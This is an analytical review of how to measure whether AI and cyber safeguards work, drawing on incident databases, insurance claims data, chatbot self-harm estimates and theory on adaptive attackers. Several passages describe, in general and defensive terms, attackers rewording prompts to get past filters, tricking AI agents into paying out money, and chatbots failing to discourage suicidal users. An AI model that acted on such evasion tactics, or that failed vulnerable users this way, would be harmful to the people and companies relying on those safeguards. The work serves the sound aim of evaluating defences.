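The systems caught between 7 and 52 of the 68 bad conversations. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 8 and raised no false alarms. LLM Guard caught 52 but also flagged 35 of the 68 corrected conversations, a false positive rate of 51%. The paper reports this rate as 40%, which is actually the share of LLM Guard's alarms that were false. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, did better than any of the ten, catching 61 with 5 false alarms. But its instructions included a list of hazards that the researchers had drawn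 up from these same incidents, which probably helped.

Replaying incidents comes closer to measuring a safeguard than counting them does, because every system is tested on the same conversations. But the result is still a detection rate on a selected set. If a chatbot already had a filter, the conversations that the filter stopped never reached the news. The test may therefore understate how well a widely used filter works, because it includes cases that the filter had already missed. Le Jeune and colleagues warn that the dataset is too small and too dependent on public reports to serve as a quantitative benchmark. It is probably most useful for showing designers what the filters overlook, such as false statements and problems that develop over several messages.

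Similar work has begun on children's safety. In *Child Safety in Generative AI*, Kong (2026) builds an evaluation framework from incidents and expert advice, partly out of concern that categories based on regulations or theory miss failures that happen in real use.

### What press reports can teach instead

Press reports rarely contain the technical detail engineers need to avoid repeating a mistake. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, accept that AIID therefore falls short of its original mission. They use the database to study what happens between companies, victims and lawmakers after a harm. They analysed 962 incidents with 4,743 reports, then read all the reports on the 48 incidents for which AIID's editors had recorded a response.

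The editors began tagging responses in 2023, hoping that companies would explain what had gone wrong. Of the 163 reports with the tag, only five were official responses from a developer or deployer, and none of the five contained enough technical detail to learn from. Many of the others recorded how victims, schools and legislators had reacted.

Those reactions can be informative. After fake nude images of girls at a New Jersey high school circulated among students, the reports show parents organising, the school promising to educate students, and the police struggling to investigate without the images. Members of Congress then reintroduced a bill against such images. The reports also suggest that a company's response depends on whom it has harmed. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, but it opened a formal investigation within a month when one of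 its systems harmed another organisation. Richards and colleagues call the evidence for this pattern tentative, which seems right given how few cases there are.

Their most surprising claim is that accountability is no more likely when the responsible company is known. Incidents in which one company both built and ran the system make up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with responses. Incidents in which nobody knows who built or ran the system make up 9.4% of the database but 29% of those with responses. However, the responses to these unattributed incidents came from the public and legislators, because there was no known company to respond. The comparison therefore shows where harm provokes public demands for action, and is poor evidence about whether companies take responsibility for their actions.

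For people who study safeguards, incident records are mainly useful for finding cases to investigate. One example is Detroit, where the police announced changes to their use of face recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

### Which problems richer reports would solve

For some purposes, proper incident reports would be much better than the newspaper stories that most of these complaints are about. Richards and colleagues describe a study of the first self-driving car crash to kill a pedestrian. The study identified 24 sources of risk, from the technology to the company's culture. It could go into such depth because regulators had published their investigations.

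For AI agents, the missing details often exist but are private. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that public sources leave out details such as the agent's written reasoning and browser history. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem when it compiled *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. The list includes 24 cases from public documents, many with too little information to grade easily, and only two more that companies shared anonymously.

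Industry has started to propose better incident records. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), a coalition of more than 120 organisations wants participating companies to disclose certain agent mishaps and preserve detailed records of them. Legal reporting requirements are limited. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents but doesn't require authorities to pool or publish them. California's law covers only a few frontier developers and the most serious events, and it doesn't require public disclosure either.

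If every report stated which controls were in place and what each one did, the 390 gaps would close and the 80-point range would narrow to one number. In practice, a few gaps would remain. Paeth and colleagues expect some information to be missing even where reporting is compulsory, because a system's logs may be inadequate or someone may have destroyed them.

But that single figure would still describe the records rather than all attacks. Company A's filter stops nine attacks in ten, yet it would still fail in 85% of the company's records, however detailed they were. To correct this, companies would also have to report the attacks their safeguards stopped, including routine ones, and they can report only the attacks they notice.

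Even a complete log of successful and stopped attacks would not show what would have happened without the safeguard. Some of the stopped attacks would have failed anyway, because the agent would have ignored the malicious instruction or had no access to anything valuable. To find out how much harm the safeguard prevented, a researcher would also need data on similar agents without it, and on how much people used the agents in each group.

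## The view that incidents must be set against how much a system is used

When doctors report more cases of a disease, epidemiologists ask how many people were exposed and whether doctors have become better at recognising it before they conclude that it has become more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues want to treat AI incidents in the same way. One of them, Sean McGregor, launched AIID, so this criticism of raw incident counts comes partly from the people who collect them. Insurers follow the same principle for commercial reasons, and they also have a list of customers who had no incidents, which no public incident database has.

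### What makes up an incident count

A reported incident is a harmful event that somebody reported, and a harmful event can only happen where there was some opportunity for it. We can therefore split any incident count into three factors:

reported incidents = exposure × (harmful events ÷ exposure) × (reported incidents ÷ harmful events)

The first bracket is the harm rate and the second is the reporting rate, so:

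reported incidents = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate

This holds by definition. To compare the year after a safeguard with the year before it, we divide one count by the other:

ratio of counts = ratio of exposures × ratio of harm rates × ratio of reporting rates

A safeguard's effectiveness is 1 minus the ratio of the harm rate with it to the harm rate without it. The ratio of incident counts equals that ratio only if exposure and reporting stayed the same, or if their changes cancelled out.

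Take an invented company whose AI agent pays refunds to customers. After the first year, the company adds a safeguard that checks each refund.

| | Year before | Year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund requests (exposure) | 1 million | 3 million | 3 |
| Wrongful payments per million requests (harm rate) | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Share of wrongful payments that become public (reporting rate) | 10% | 20% | 2 |
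| Public incidents | 10 | 30 | 3 |

The safeguard is 50% effective, but the number of public incidents triples. An analyst who corrects only for the growth in requests will find 10 incidents per million requests in both years and conclude that the safeguard does nothing. The analyst also needs the reporting rate to get the right answer.

Mengesha and colleagues break the reporting rate down further. Before an incident reaches a public database, somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and pass the record on. The database's editors then have to pick up the report and judge that it is in scope. If half of the remaining cases drop out at each of these six steps, only 1 in 64 gets through. A shocking chatbot reply that goes viral has a good chance of being included, but a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people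 speak English may never appear.

Other industries have sometimes estimated what share of incidents gets reported. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a study which estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife in the United States reach the FAA's reporting systems. With a rate that high, better reporting could raise the count by about a tenth at most (1 ÷ 0.91 = 1.10), so a bigger increase must mean more collisions. The FAA achieves this rate by collecting reports from several groups of people. At least ten other systems add to the main one, and air traffic staff alone supply 7% of the reports.

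### Asking questions that have a denominator

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method called SORT, which requires the analyst to specify exactly what to count and what to divide it by. The name stands for Subject at risk, Opportunity for harm, Risk event and Timeframe. Each question has the form "Among S that O, how many R per T?" They modelled this on a template doctors use to frame questions about treatments.

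A narrowly worded question can leave almost nothing to count. If an analyst asks about teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help, cases involving adults or teenagers who survived match only partly. The researchers advise changing the question when there are many partial matches and few full ones.

The analyst then estimates both the exposure and the total harm for two periods. There are four levels of evidence:

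1. Direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as the crash reports that carmakers file with regulators, which analysts can compare with miles driven.
2. A combination of partial sources. To estimate how many people cloned-voice scams could reach, for example, an analyst might combine census data on age with a survey about scams.
3. A plausible range from experts.
4. No estimate, if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

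The weaker of the two estimates sets the confidence in the result. The directions of the two trends then determine the category:

| Category | Exposure | Harm rate | Suggested reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Urgent investigation, possibly regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Continued monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Protection for those still affected |
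| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Possibly nothing new |

A fifth label, Unclassifiable, covers cases where the analyst can't determine one of the trends.

The researchers take "Mitigating" to suggest that existing safeguards are working, but the trend alone doesn't show this because it may be confounded. If the first people to tell chatbots about suicidal thoughts were mostly very ill and later users were mostly less ill, the harm rate could fall without any new safeguard.

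Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the available data rarely match a policy's dates exactly. Their method also misses any spike that reverses within a year, because it compares one whole period with the next.

### The chatbot and self-harm estimate

Their example is US conversations in which someone seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask in how many of these conversations, in 2024 and in 2025, the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

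To estimate exposure, they started with ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, 140 million in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. They used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to estimate the total for all chatbots, assumed that 18% of users were American, and filled the gaps between months with straight lines. This gave 34 million weekly US users at the start of 2024 and 243 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI had reported that around 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that percentage to all chatbots gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

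To estimate harm, they used OpenAI's own figures on how often its models respond badly in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. They estimated that the share of undesired responses was about 60% until July 2025, 20% after GPT-5 came out in August, and 8% after OpenAI updated the model in October. Multiplying each month's conversations by that month's percentage gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

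Harmful conversations rose by two thirds while relevant conversations tripled, so the harm rate fell from 60% to 33%. Had the rate stayed at 60%, there would have been 7.2 million harmful conversations in 2025 instead of 4 million. As a measure of effectiveness, this is a 44% reduction (1 − 4/7.2). The researchers' classifier, which allows for errors in the estimates, assigns 58.6% of the weight to "Mitigating", 31.6% to "Unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "Escalating".

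This demonstrates well why exposure matters, but the fall in the harm rate was an input to the calculation. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by OpenAI's percentages, so dividing harm by exposure gives back those percentages, averaged over the year with more weight on the busier months.

OpenAI's figures describe its own models and come from conversations it chose because they were challenging. The 60% therefore probably overstates how often ordinary conversations went wrong. OpenAI's data don't cover any model before GPT-4o, so the figure for early 2024 is partly a guess. Some users also choose models older than the default.

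Applying the figures to other companies is the least certain step. OpenAI's share of chatbot users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, and Google had published nothing similar for Gemini by May 2026. Most of the widely reported suicides involve teenagers, who are keen users of companion characters like those on Character.AI. If only OpenAI improved, everyone else stayed at 60%, and OpenAI had two thirds of the conversations in 2025, the overall rate would have fallen to 42%, and the apparent effectiveness would drop from 44% to 30%. This objection therefore changes the size of the fall but not its direction.

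The incident databases give only a lower bound on the harm. A language model searched AIID and found 2 matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. Of those 12, six were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three were reports of safety tests, and three were broad stories about many users. One of the broad stories reported an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The model also estimated how many harmful conversations each incident covered. Its total for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025, almost all from two of the broad stories. Even the higher figure is less than 3% of the 4 million.

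The OECD's AIM gave 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. They call the databases consistent with their estimate in that harm rose in both.

The databases don't support the fall in the harm rate, though. Individual cases tripled in AIID (from 2 to 6) and in AIM (from 1 to 3), and the estimated number of relevant conversations also tripled. If the reporting rate had stayed the same, the harm rate would be flat and the new models would appear to have had no effect. For the count to triple while the harm rate fell by 44%, the reporting rate would have had to rise by about 80% (3 ÷ (3 × 0.56) = 1.8). That seems quite possible, since lawsuits over chatbots and suicide drew a lot of press attention, but nobody has measured it. The case counts are also very small, and a suicide is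 much rarer and graver than a bad reply.

The classifier's output would be practically the same if both databases were empty. Its percentages are also hard to interpret because it draws the harm and exposure estimates independently, even though one was calculated from the other here. If the true share of users with suicidal thoughts were 0.3% instead of 0.15%, both estimates would double and the harm rate wouldn't change.

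OpenAI's comparison of its models is thus the main evidence in this case that a safeguard helped. Mengesha and colleagues say that measuring harms this private requires surveys and company data, because individual reports can't capture them. Deliberate attacks are even harder to measure, and in their other examples they find cyberattacks and deepfake scams unclassifiable.

### What insurers know about their customers

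An insurer that covers 5,000 companies can ask each one about its safeguards before selling it a policy. It then learns about most serious losses, because customers must report them to be paid. It can therefore compare claim rates in the same year for companies with and without a given safeguard.

The clearest example is *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023 by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan. It matched customers' answers to a security questionnaire with cyber insurance claims data for November 2020 to November 2021, including reported incidents that caused no insured loss. For each yes-or-no question, the analysts calculated a "signal strength", which is the probability of a claim among companies that answered no divided by the probability among those that answered yes. A signal strength of 2 means that companies without the safeguard were twice as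 likely to make a claim, which corresponds to an effectiveness of 50% if nothing else differed between the groups.

| Safeguard | Signal strength | Effectiveness it would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings on every system ("hardening") | 5.58 | 82% |
| Control of administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 66% |
| Advanced security software on laptops and servers | 2.23 | 55% |
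| Target of fixing high-severity flaws within 7 days | 2.19 | 54% |
| Target of fixing critical flaws within 7 days | 1.57 | 36% |
| Multi-factor authentication in all three areas that Marsh asked about | 1.44 | 31% |
| Multi-factor authentication for administrators | 0.85 | −18% |

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Taken literally, the last row means that requiring MFA for administrators makes a company more likely to be hacked, which is hard to believe. Marsh McLennan describes this safeguard as having no discernible effect on its own. The result might be due to chance, or companies that expect to be attacked might be more likely to adopt the safeguard.

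Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK*, a review of research on cyber losses, show that simple comparisons can link higher security spending, or installing updates, with more break-ins. When researchers account for how attractive a company is to attackers and how exposed it is, they find that security measures do matter.

Confounding can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is. Marsh McLennan tested each safeguard without accounting for the others, and notes that they are correlated. A company that fixes high-severity flaws within a week probably also fixes critical ones, trains its staff and keeps good backups. The 2.19 then reflects the combined effect of these measures. This might be why the target for high-severity flaws looks more useful than the one for critical flaws, which are more dangerous.

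The top result has another weakness. Automated hardening was in place at 96% of the companies, which leaves only 4% to compare them with. Imagine an insurer with 1,000 customers and 15 claims:

- Of the 960 customers with hardening, 12 make a claim (1.25%).
- Of the 40 customers without it, 3 make a claim (7.5%).

The signal strength is 6, close to what Marsh McLennan found. It would have been almost 9 if one of the large group's 12 claims had come from the small group, and below 4 if one of the small group's 3 had come from the large group. A bigger insurer would have steadier figures, but a company that skips something 96% of its peers do is likely to be unusual in other ways.

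The follow-up study covered thousands of organisations and reported much smaller differences. According to Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), companies that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to suffer a material cyber event. Planning ranked fifth in effectiveness among the study's twelve safeguards. Each additional 25% of computers with security software was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach, and phishing-resistant MFA was associated with a 9% lower likelihood than ordinary MFA.

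The finding on rehearsals is odd because a response plan is used only after a breach. Marsh says planning leads companies to improve their other defences, but it is at least as likely that careful companies both rehearse and have good defences. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025), an account of the same study, adds that nearly everyone now has some form of MFA, so having it no longer distinguishes one company from another. Claims data can't show much about a safeguard when nearly every customer has it.

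### What eighteen studies add up to

Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed 18 studies that link safeguards to real security outcomes. Eleven came from industry, including several based on insurance claims, and seven from universities. The studies defined and tested safeguards differently, so Woods and Seymour couldn't average the results. Instead, they looked for measures that repeatedly ranked among the most effective. These were reducing the number of ways into a company's network and installing security updates quickly.

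One study in the review looked at web hosting companies whose servers criminals had used for phishing and other abuse. The number of internet addresses and domains a company managed, a measure of its exposure, explained 71% of the variation in abuse. Dozens of measures of security explained another 3%. In another study, a company's revenue was the best predictor of whether it would make a claim. So the companies with the most incidents may mostly be the biggest ones.

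Insurers can compare the number of incidents with the number of customers, but this measure is fairly crude because the number of attacks varies enormously between customers. Financial firms have good defences but still suffer many incidents because criminals prefer to attack them. Woods and Seymour caution against taking this as a sign that the defences fail.

Estimates of how well MFA works depend heavily on what incidents are divided by. A Microsoft study in the review found that MFA reduced the risk of an account being taken over by 99%. In Marsh McLennan's claims data, even broad use of MFA implied a reduction of only 31%. Woods and Seymour suggest that companies apply MFA unevenly, or that Marsh's large customers face more skilled attackers. The two figures also measure different outcomes, account takeovers and insurance claims. If stolen passwords led to only a third of claims, a perfect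 defence against them could prevent only a third of claims. Both studies can therefore be right, because a safeguard can protect individual accounts well and still reduce a company's overall risk only modestly.

The insurer At-Bay found that 0.19% of customers running their own Microsoft email servers made a claim, against 0.14% of those using Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07% of those using Google's. Using Google's email instead of running a Microsoft server therefore seems to prevent 63% of claims, but the companies that choose Google may be smaller or younger. Another insurer, Coalition, reduced differences in size by comparing only businesses with more than $100 million in revenue, and still found that those running their own Microsoft servers were far more likely to make a claim.

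Another result in the review shows how such comparisons can mislead. Among companies hit by ransomware, 69% of those with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. MFA does not restore locked files, so the most likely explanation is that companies with MFA are better run and have better ways to recover.

*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, a 2023 study by Gandal, Moore, Riordan and Barnir, tries to deal with this. It uses a survey of companies in Israel. Of those with six basic measures, such as a strong password policy and up-to-date software, 42% reported an attack in the past year, compared with 80% of the others. The researchers then used instrumental variables, a method that relies on an outside influence that leads companies to adopt safeguards but doesn't otherwise affect whether they suffer incidents. They still found that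 safeguards reduce incidents. The result depends on that influence having no other effect, and on companies knowing about their incidents and admitting them.

Customers may also be wrong, or dishonest, about their safeguards. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) analyses when insurers should check, given that customers can exaggerate their security to get a lower premium. Companies that falsely report having a safeguard are counted as protected, which makes the safeguard look less effective than it is. But if the insurer checks only customers who make an insurance claim and corrects their answers, the safeguard can look more effective than it is, because dishonest companies that were hacked move to the unprotected group while those that weren't hacked stay in the protected group.

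### Who publishes the figures

Most of this evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in the results, and a company is unlikely to publish a study showing that its product doesn't work. Marsh McLennan sells insurance services and risk advice, and it tested safeguards that it already recommends to customers. The 99% figure for MFA is Microsoft's finding about its own product.

Woods and Seymour state at the top of their review that they were both affiliated with the insurer Coalition, whose claims report is one of their 18 sources. They argue that commercial bias would have favoured products, whereas their top two measures are mostly work that a company's own IT staff can do with free guidance. That's a fair point, but it doesn't help with the confounding. They also note that researchers tend to study what they can measure from outside a company's network, so a safeguard missing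 from the rankings might still be good.

Still, this is much better evidence than a count of news stories. The claims studies include companies without incidents. Several datasets support quick updates, as does a clear understanding of how attacks work. It is reasonable to believe that these measures help, but the exact percentages deserve much less trust.

### Insurance for AI

As of autumn 2026, AI insurers don't appear to have published anything comparable. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (June 2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, reports that "systematic agent-insurance claim histories do not yet exist". It therefore assumes loss sizes for different scenarios and uses records from cyber insurance and software failures to check that they are realistic. It uses AI incident databases only to identify kinds of harm and biases in reporting. Such claim histories are unlikely to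 have appeared in the few months since, because even Marsh McLennan's first study needed a full year of claims.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), published a month later, expresses optimism that AI insurers can learn faster than cyber insurers, who took about three decades. It also argues that insurers can make their customers safer. As evidence, it reports that the best quarter of cyber insurers paid out a 29% smaller share of their premiums in claims than the market as a whole, on average over eight years. It attributes part of this difference to the safeguards those insurers demand and the advice they give.

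That is weak evidence about safeguards. The best quarter of any group will beat the average, and an insurer can reach the top quarter by charging more, choosing safer customers or being lucky. The paper acknowledges that scholars are generally sceptical that cyber insurers improve security, partly because insurance can encourage crime. To separate these explanations, an insurer would have to publish claim rates for similar customers with and without a given safeguard.

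A new insurer might not need decades to do so. Coalition and At-Bay were both less than eight years old when Woods and Seymour reviewed their studies. An AI insurer would have to ask about specific safeguards, such as whether a person approves an agent's payments. It would also have to record how much each customer's agents do. Without that record, a bank whose agent makes a million payments a year would count the same as a florist whose agent answers ten emails a day.

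## The view that attackers make findings about safeguards go out of date

Suppose an insurer finds that customers with a certain email filter suffered 60% fewer frauds last year. Even if it compared very similar customers and counted every email they received, the 60% would reflect the tactics fraudsters used last year. Fraudsters who lose money because of the filter have good reason to change tactics this year.

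An adaptive adversary is a person or group that changes its behaviour in response to safeguards. Security researchers argue that when adaptive adversaries cause the harm, nobody can measure a safeguard's effectiveness once and rely on the figure later. The safeguard's effectiveness depends on what attackers know, what else they could attack and how much effort they think the target is worth, all of which can change once the safeguard becomes common. Incident databases record only past events, some of them years late, so even a perfect study of them might show only which safeguards used to work.

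### Four ways to respond to a safeguard

Attackers can learn to evade the safeguard. If the filter blocks a scammer's message, the scammer can reword it until one version gets through, then share that version with others. As the trick spreads, the filter's measured effect falls and total harm rises towards its old level.

Attackers can also move to targets that lack the safeguard, which is called displacement. The guarded company suffers fewer attacks, but comparing it with unguarded companies exaggerates the safeguard's effect, because those companies now receive the diverted attacks on top of their own. Total harm falls by less than the comparison suggests, and may not fall at all.

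Attackers can avoid a safeguard built into one tool by switching to another. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where the developer can't filter its replies or close the user's account. Suppose criminals make 1,000 scam calls a month with a commercial voice-cloning service, which then adds a consent check that stops 900 of them. If the criminals make 700 of the blocked calls with an open-weight model instead, the service's records show a 90% drop, but the total number of scam calls falls by only 20%. Incident databases might not reveal the switch, because victims can rarely tell which software produced the voice.

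Attackers can also hide their attacks. Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, pointed out on a mailing list that people know when someone has stolen their chair but may not know whether they got hacked today. Suppose that 100 attacks a month succeed before and after a company adds a safeguard. Victims used to notice 60 of them, but attackers now erase their traces and victims notice only 20. The safeguard looks 67% effective, although total harm is unchanged, or higher if undetected attackers stay in the system longer.

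When attackers learn to get around a safeguard, the records eventually show it becoming less effective. It is harder to notice when attackers move elsewhere, switch tools or hide, because these changes make the records look better.

### How 7.5% can look like 97%

Displacement can greatly distort a comparison even when the records are complete. Suppose 100 deployments of an AI agent each face 10 attempts a month to trick the agent into paying out money, and 20% of attempts succeed, causing 200 incidents a month. Half the deployments then adopt a filter that cuts the success rate to 5%.

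| | Incidents, guarded half | Incidents, unguarded half | Total | Apparent effectiveness | Fall in total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 100 | 100 | 200 | – | – |
| Attackers stay put | 25 | 100 | 125 | 75% | 37.5% |
| 80% of attempts on guarded systems move | 5 | 180 | 185 | 97% | 7.5% |
| 80% move, and success against the filter rises to 15% | 15 | 180 | 195 | 92% | 2.5% |
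| Success against the filter is 15%, and attackers stay put | 75 | 100 | 175 | 25% | 12.5% |

In the third row, 400 of the 500 attempts on guarded systems move to unguarded ones. That leaves 100 attempts on guarded systems, of which 5 succeed, and 900 on unguarded systems, of which 180 succeed. An analyst who compares successes in the two halves would estimate the filter's effectiveness as 1 − 5/180, or 97%. But the filter is only 75% effective per attempt, and total harm is 7.5% lower than it would be with no filter.

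Each of these figures answers a different question. Someone designing a filter needs the 75%. A company deciding whether to buy one cares about its own losses, which fall by 95%, from two incidents a month to one every ten months. A regulator cares about the 7.5%, which is the product of three numbers:

fall in total harm = share of attempts originally aimed at guarded systems × share of those that stay × effectiveness per attempt

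Here that is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.075.

Dividing incidents by attempts would recover the 75%, because 5 of 100 attempts succeed on guarded systems and 180 of 900 on unguarded ones. But it wouldn't show that 400 attempts had moved to unguarded systems. For that, the analyst needs the number of attempts on both groups before and after the filter was introduced, and few companies know how many attacks on them failed.

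When attackers learn to beat the filter 15% of the time, it is only 25% effective per attempt. The comparison between the two halves still gives 92%, because most attackers still avoid guarded systems. The rise from 5% to 15% might not be due to learning, since the average success rate against the filter also goes up if amateurs leave and experts stay.

There are fewer incidents in total when attackers ignore a weak filter (175) than when they avoid a strong one (185). The weak filter prevents 25 incidents because it faces 500 attempts, while the strong one faces only 100 and prevents 15. Installing the strong filter on every system would therefore do far more good than installing it on half of them, because attackers couldn't switch to unprotected systems. All 1,000 attempts would meet the filter and only 50 would succeed, 75% fewer than with no filter. This assumes that attackers wouldn't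 respond by working harder to get past the filter, which seems optimistic.

### Why past behaviour is a poor guide to a new policy

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Lucas raised the same problem with predictions of how a whole economy would respond to a new policy. In past data, unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher. The main forecasting models therefore implied that a government could keep unemployment down permanently by accepting permanently higher inflation.

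Lucas explained with a simple model why this could fail. A business that sees the price of its product rise can't immediately tell whether customers want more of that product or whether all prices are going up. It guesses that the cause is partly extra demand, so it produces more. Output therefore depends on how far prices exceed what businesses expected:

output = normal output + a constant × (actual prices − expected prices)

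While inflation moves around a steady average, the data show a dependable link between inflation and output. If a government raises inflation permanently, businesses come to expect it, the gap between actual and expected inflation returns to zero on average, and output goes back to normal. The link was real, but it depended on businesses not expecting the policy.

His general argument, now known as the Lucas critique, is that an economic model summarises people's decisions and that the best decision changes when the policy does. An estimate made under the old policy can therefore be wrong under the new one, however well it fits the past. Similarly, if 5% of attacks on a filter succeed while half of all systems use it, that rate partly reflects how hard attackers work to beat the filter at that level of use. If a law then requires every system to use the filter, attackers gain much more by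 beating it.

Expectations can change the size of an effect a lot. Lucas considered a tax credit for companies that invest. In one fairly realistic case, a credit that companies expect to be brief raises investment about 4.5 times as much as one they expect to last, because they hurry to invest while they can. A short trial of a safeguard could likewise make its effect look larger than it will be once the safeguard is permanent, because attackers may wait out a filter they expect to disappear in a month but look for a way around one they know will stay.

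Lucas accepted that the models forecast the next few quarters well, because forecasters kept correcting them for recent errors. An insurer can likewise keep adjusting to recent claims and set next month's premiums sensibly. But the claims data would be much less reliable for predicting what happens if the insurer requires every customer to install the filter.

Lucas also thought that people's responses become predictable when a policy follows a known rule. Researchers could therefore study a rule for maintaining a safeguard, such as fixing every new bypass within a week, by comparing companies that follow it with companies that take three months. Those findings might outlast any particular version of the filter. Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to forecast people's responses must tell them the policy, but this is harder to do with attackers than with taxpayers.

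### Making evasion expensive

Computer scientists have studied a related problem with rules that accept or reject people. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children do better at school when their parents own many books. If a school used the number of books to choose students, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

The researchers describe the situation as a game with two players. Jury publishes a rule for whom to accept. Contestant sees the rule and can pay to change their own characteristics before Jury applies it, but will do so only if being accepted is worth more than the change costs. Jury tries to write a rule that still judges people correctly by what they were like before any change.

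Suppose the school wants families that own at least 100 books, and parents will pay for up to 60 more to get a place. If the school requires 100, a family with 40 will buy 60 and get in. If it requires 160, a family with 100 will still buy the 60 it needs, but a family with 99 won't buy 61. The rule now selects the right families, but some that already owned enough books have to buy up to 60 they don't need.

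Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to find a nearly optimal rule for a broad class of costs like this one. They tested it on real reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, with a model of how spammers would alter them. Their method beat a standard spam filter even when the spammers changed little and the assumed costs were somewhat wrong. But they also prove that, for costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to local optima, which are rules that no small change would improve. It shows that no efficient method can always find one unless a standard assumption in computer science is false.

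Designers probably can't compute a filter that attackers will never beat, but they can look for features that are hard for attackers to change. A spammer can easily reword a message, but removing its link to malicious software defeats the message's purpose. Similarly, I expect a limit on how much money an AI agent can transfer to stay effective longer than a filter for suspicious phrases, because a thief needs the transfer but not any particular phrase.

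In the game, Contestant knows the rule and the costs and responds perfectly at once. Real attackers often have to learn how to respond by trial and error, so a safeguard can perform better at first than the theory predicts and then get worse.

### Retraining on last month's attacks

Developers often respond to changing attacks by retraining a filter on recent ones. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys research on predictions that change what they predict. For example, if a traffic app predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to that road and it fills up. Similarly, a filter trained on January's attacks influences which attacks arrive in February.

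In the theory, each possible filter leads to a particular set of attacks if a company uses it. If that set changes only slightly when the filter changes, repeated retraining settles on a final filter, and each round closes at least a fixed proportion of the remaining distance. If each round halves the distance, about 3% is left after five rounds. If attackers react more strongly, retraining may never settle. The proof also requires mathematical conditions that modern neural networks generally don't meet, so it offers developers little reassurance.

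A filter can settle down without being good. It is "performatively stable" if it is the best one for the attacks that occur while it is in use. A very different filter might have led to less harm, but the company can't tell from its data, because nobody has seen how attackers would respond to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

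The basic theory also assumes that deploying the same filter always leads to the same attacks, whether in its first month or its twelfth, which excludes attackers who remember what they have learned. Later work relaxes this assumption. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the original framework also doesn't consider the case in which no system is in use. It therefore can't define the effect of introducing one, and measuring a safeguard's effectiveness means estimating that effect.

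*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of the wider field, adds that performative prediction makes assumptions about how smoothly people's behaviour changes instead of modelling what they want. The theory is more general as a result, but it can't explain why an attacker would give up.

### When attackers give up

The strongest reply to the pessimists is that some attackers give up, which can protect even targets without the safeguard. *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft* (Shavell, 1991) distinguishes three effects of protecting a house. Bars on the windows may send a thief to a neighbour (diversion). A safe may reduce what the thief can take (theft reduction). And if enough houses are hard to rob, burglary pays less and thieves do less of it (deterrence).

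A thief can see window bars from the street but not a safe. Hidden precautions like safes therefore can't divert a thief from one house to the next, though they can deter theft in general if thieves know that many houses have them.

Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, uses a similar argument for stolen cars. In his model, a thief steals a car if the expected gain, minus the expected punishment, at least covers the cost of the attempt. We can apply this to the 100 agents by leaving out punishment and assuming that a successful attack earns $500 and an attempt costs $70:

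- An attempt on an unguarded agent earns $100 on average (20% of $500), a profit of $30.
- An attempt on a guarded agent earns $25 on average (5% of $500), a loss of $45.
- If attackers can't tell which half is guarded, an attempt earns $62.50 on average, a loss of $7.50.

If attackers can see which agents have the filter, they all attack the unguarded half, and the total stays at 200 incidents. If they can't see it, they stop attacking, and even the unguarded agents are safe. A comparison of guarded and unguarded agents would then show no difference, and an analyst might conclude that the filter is useless.

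This result depends on attempts being expensive. If software can make an attempt for $1, attacking at random is still very profitable. Attackers can also afford to test each agent first to see which ones have the filter. Hidden safeguards are therefore likely to be better at deterring attacks that need human effort, such as a long phone call, than fully automated ones.

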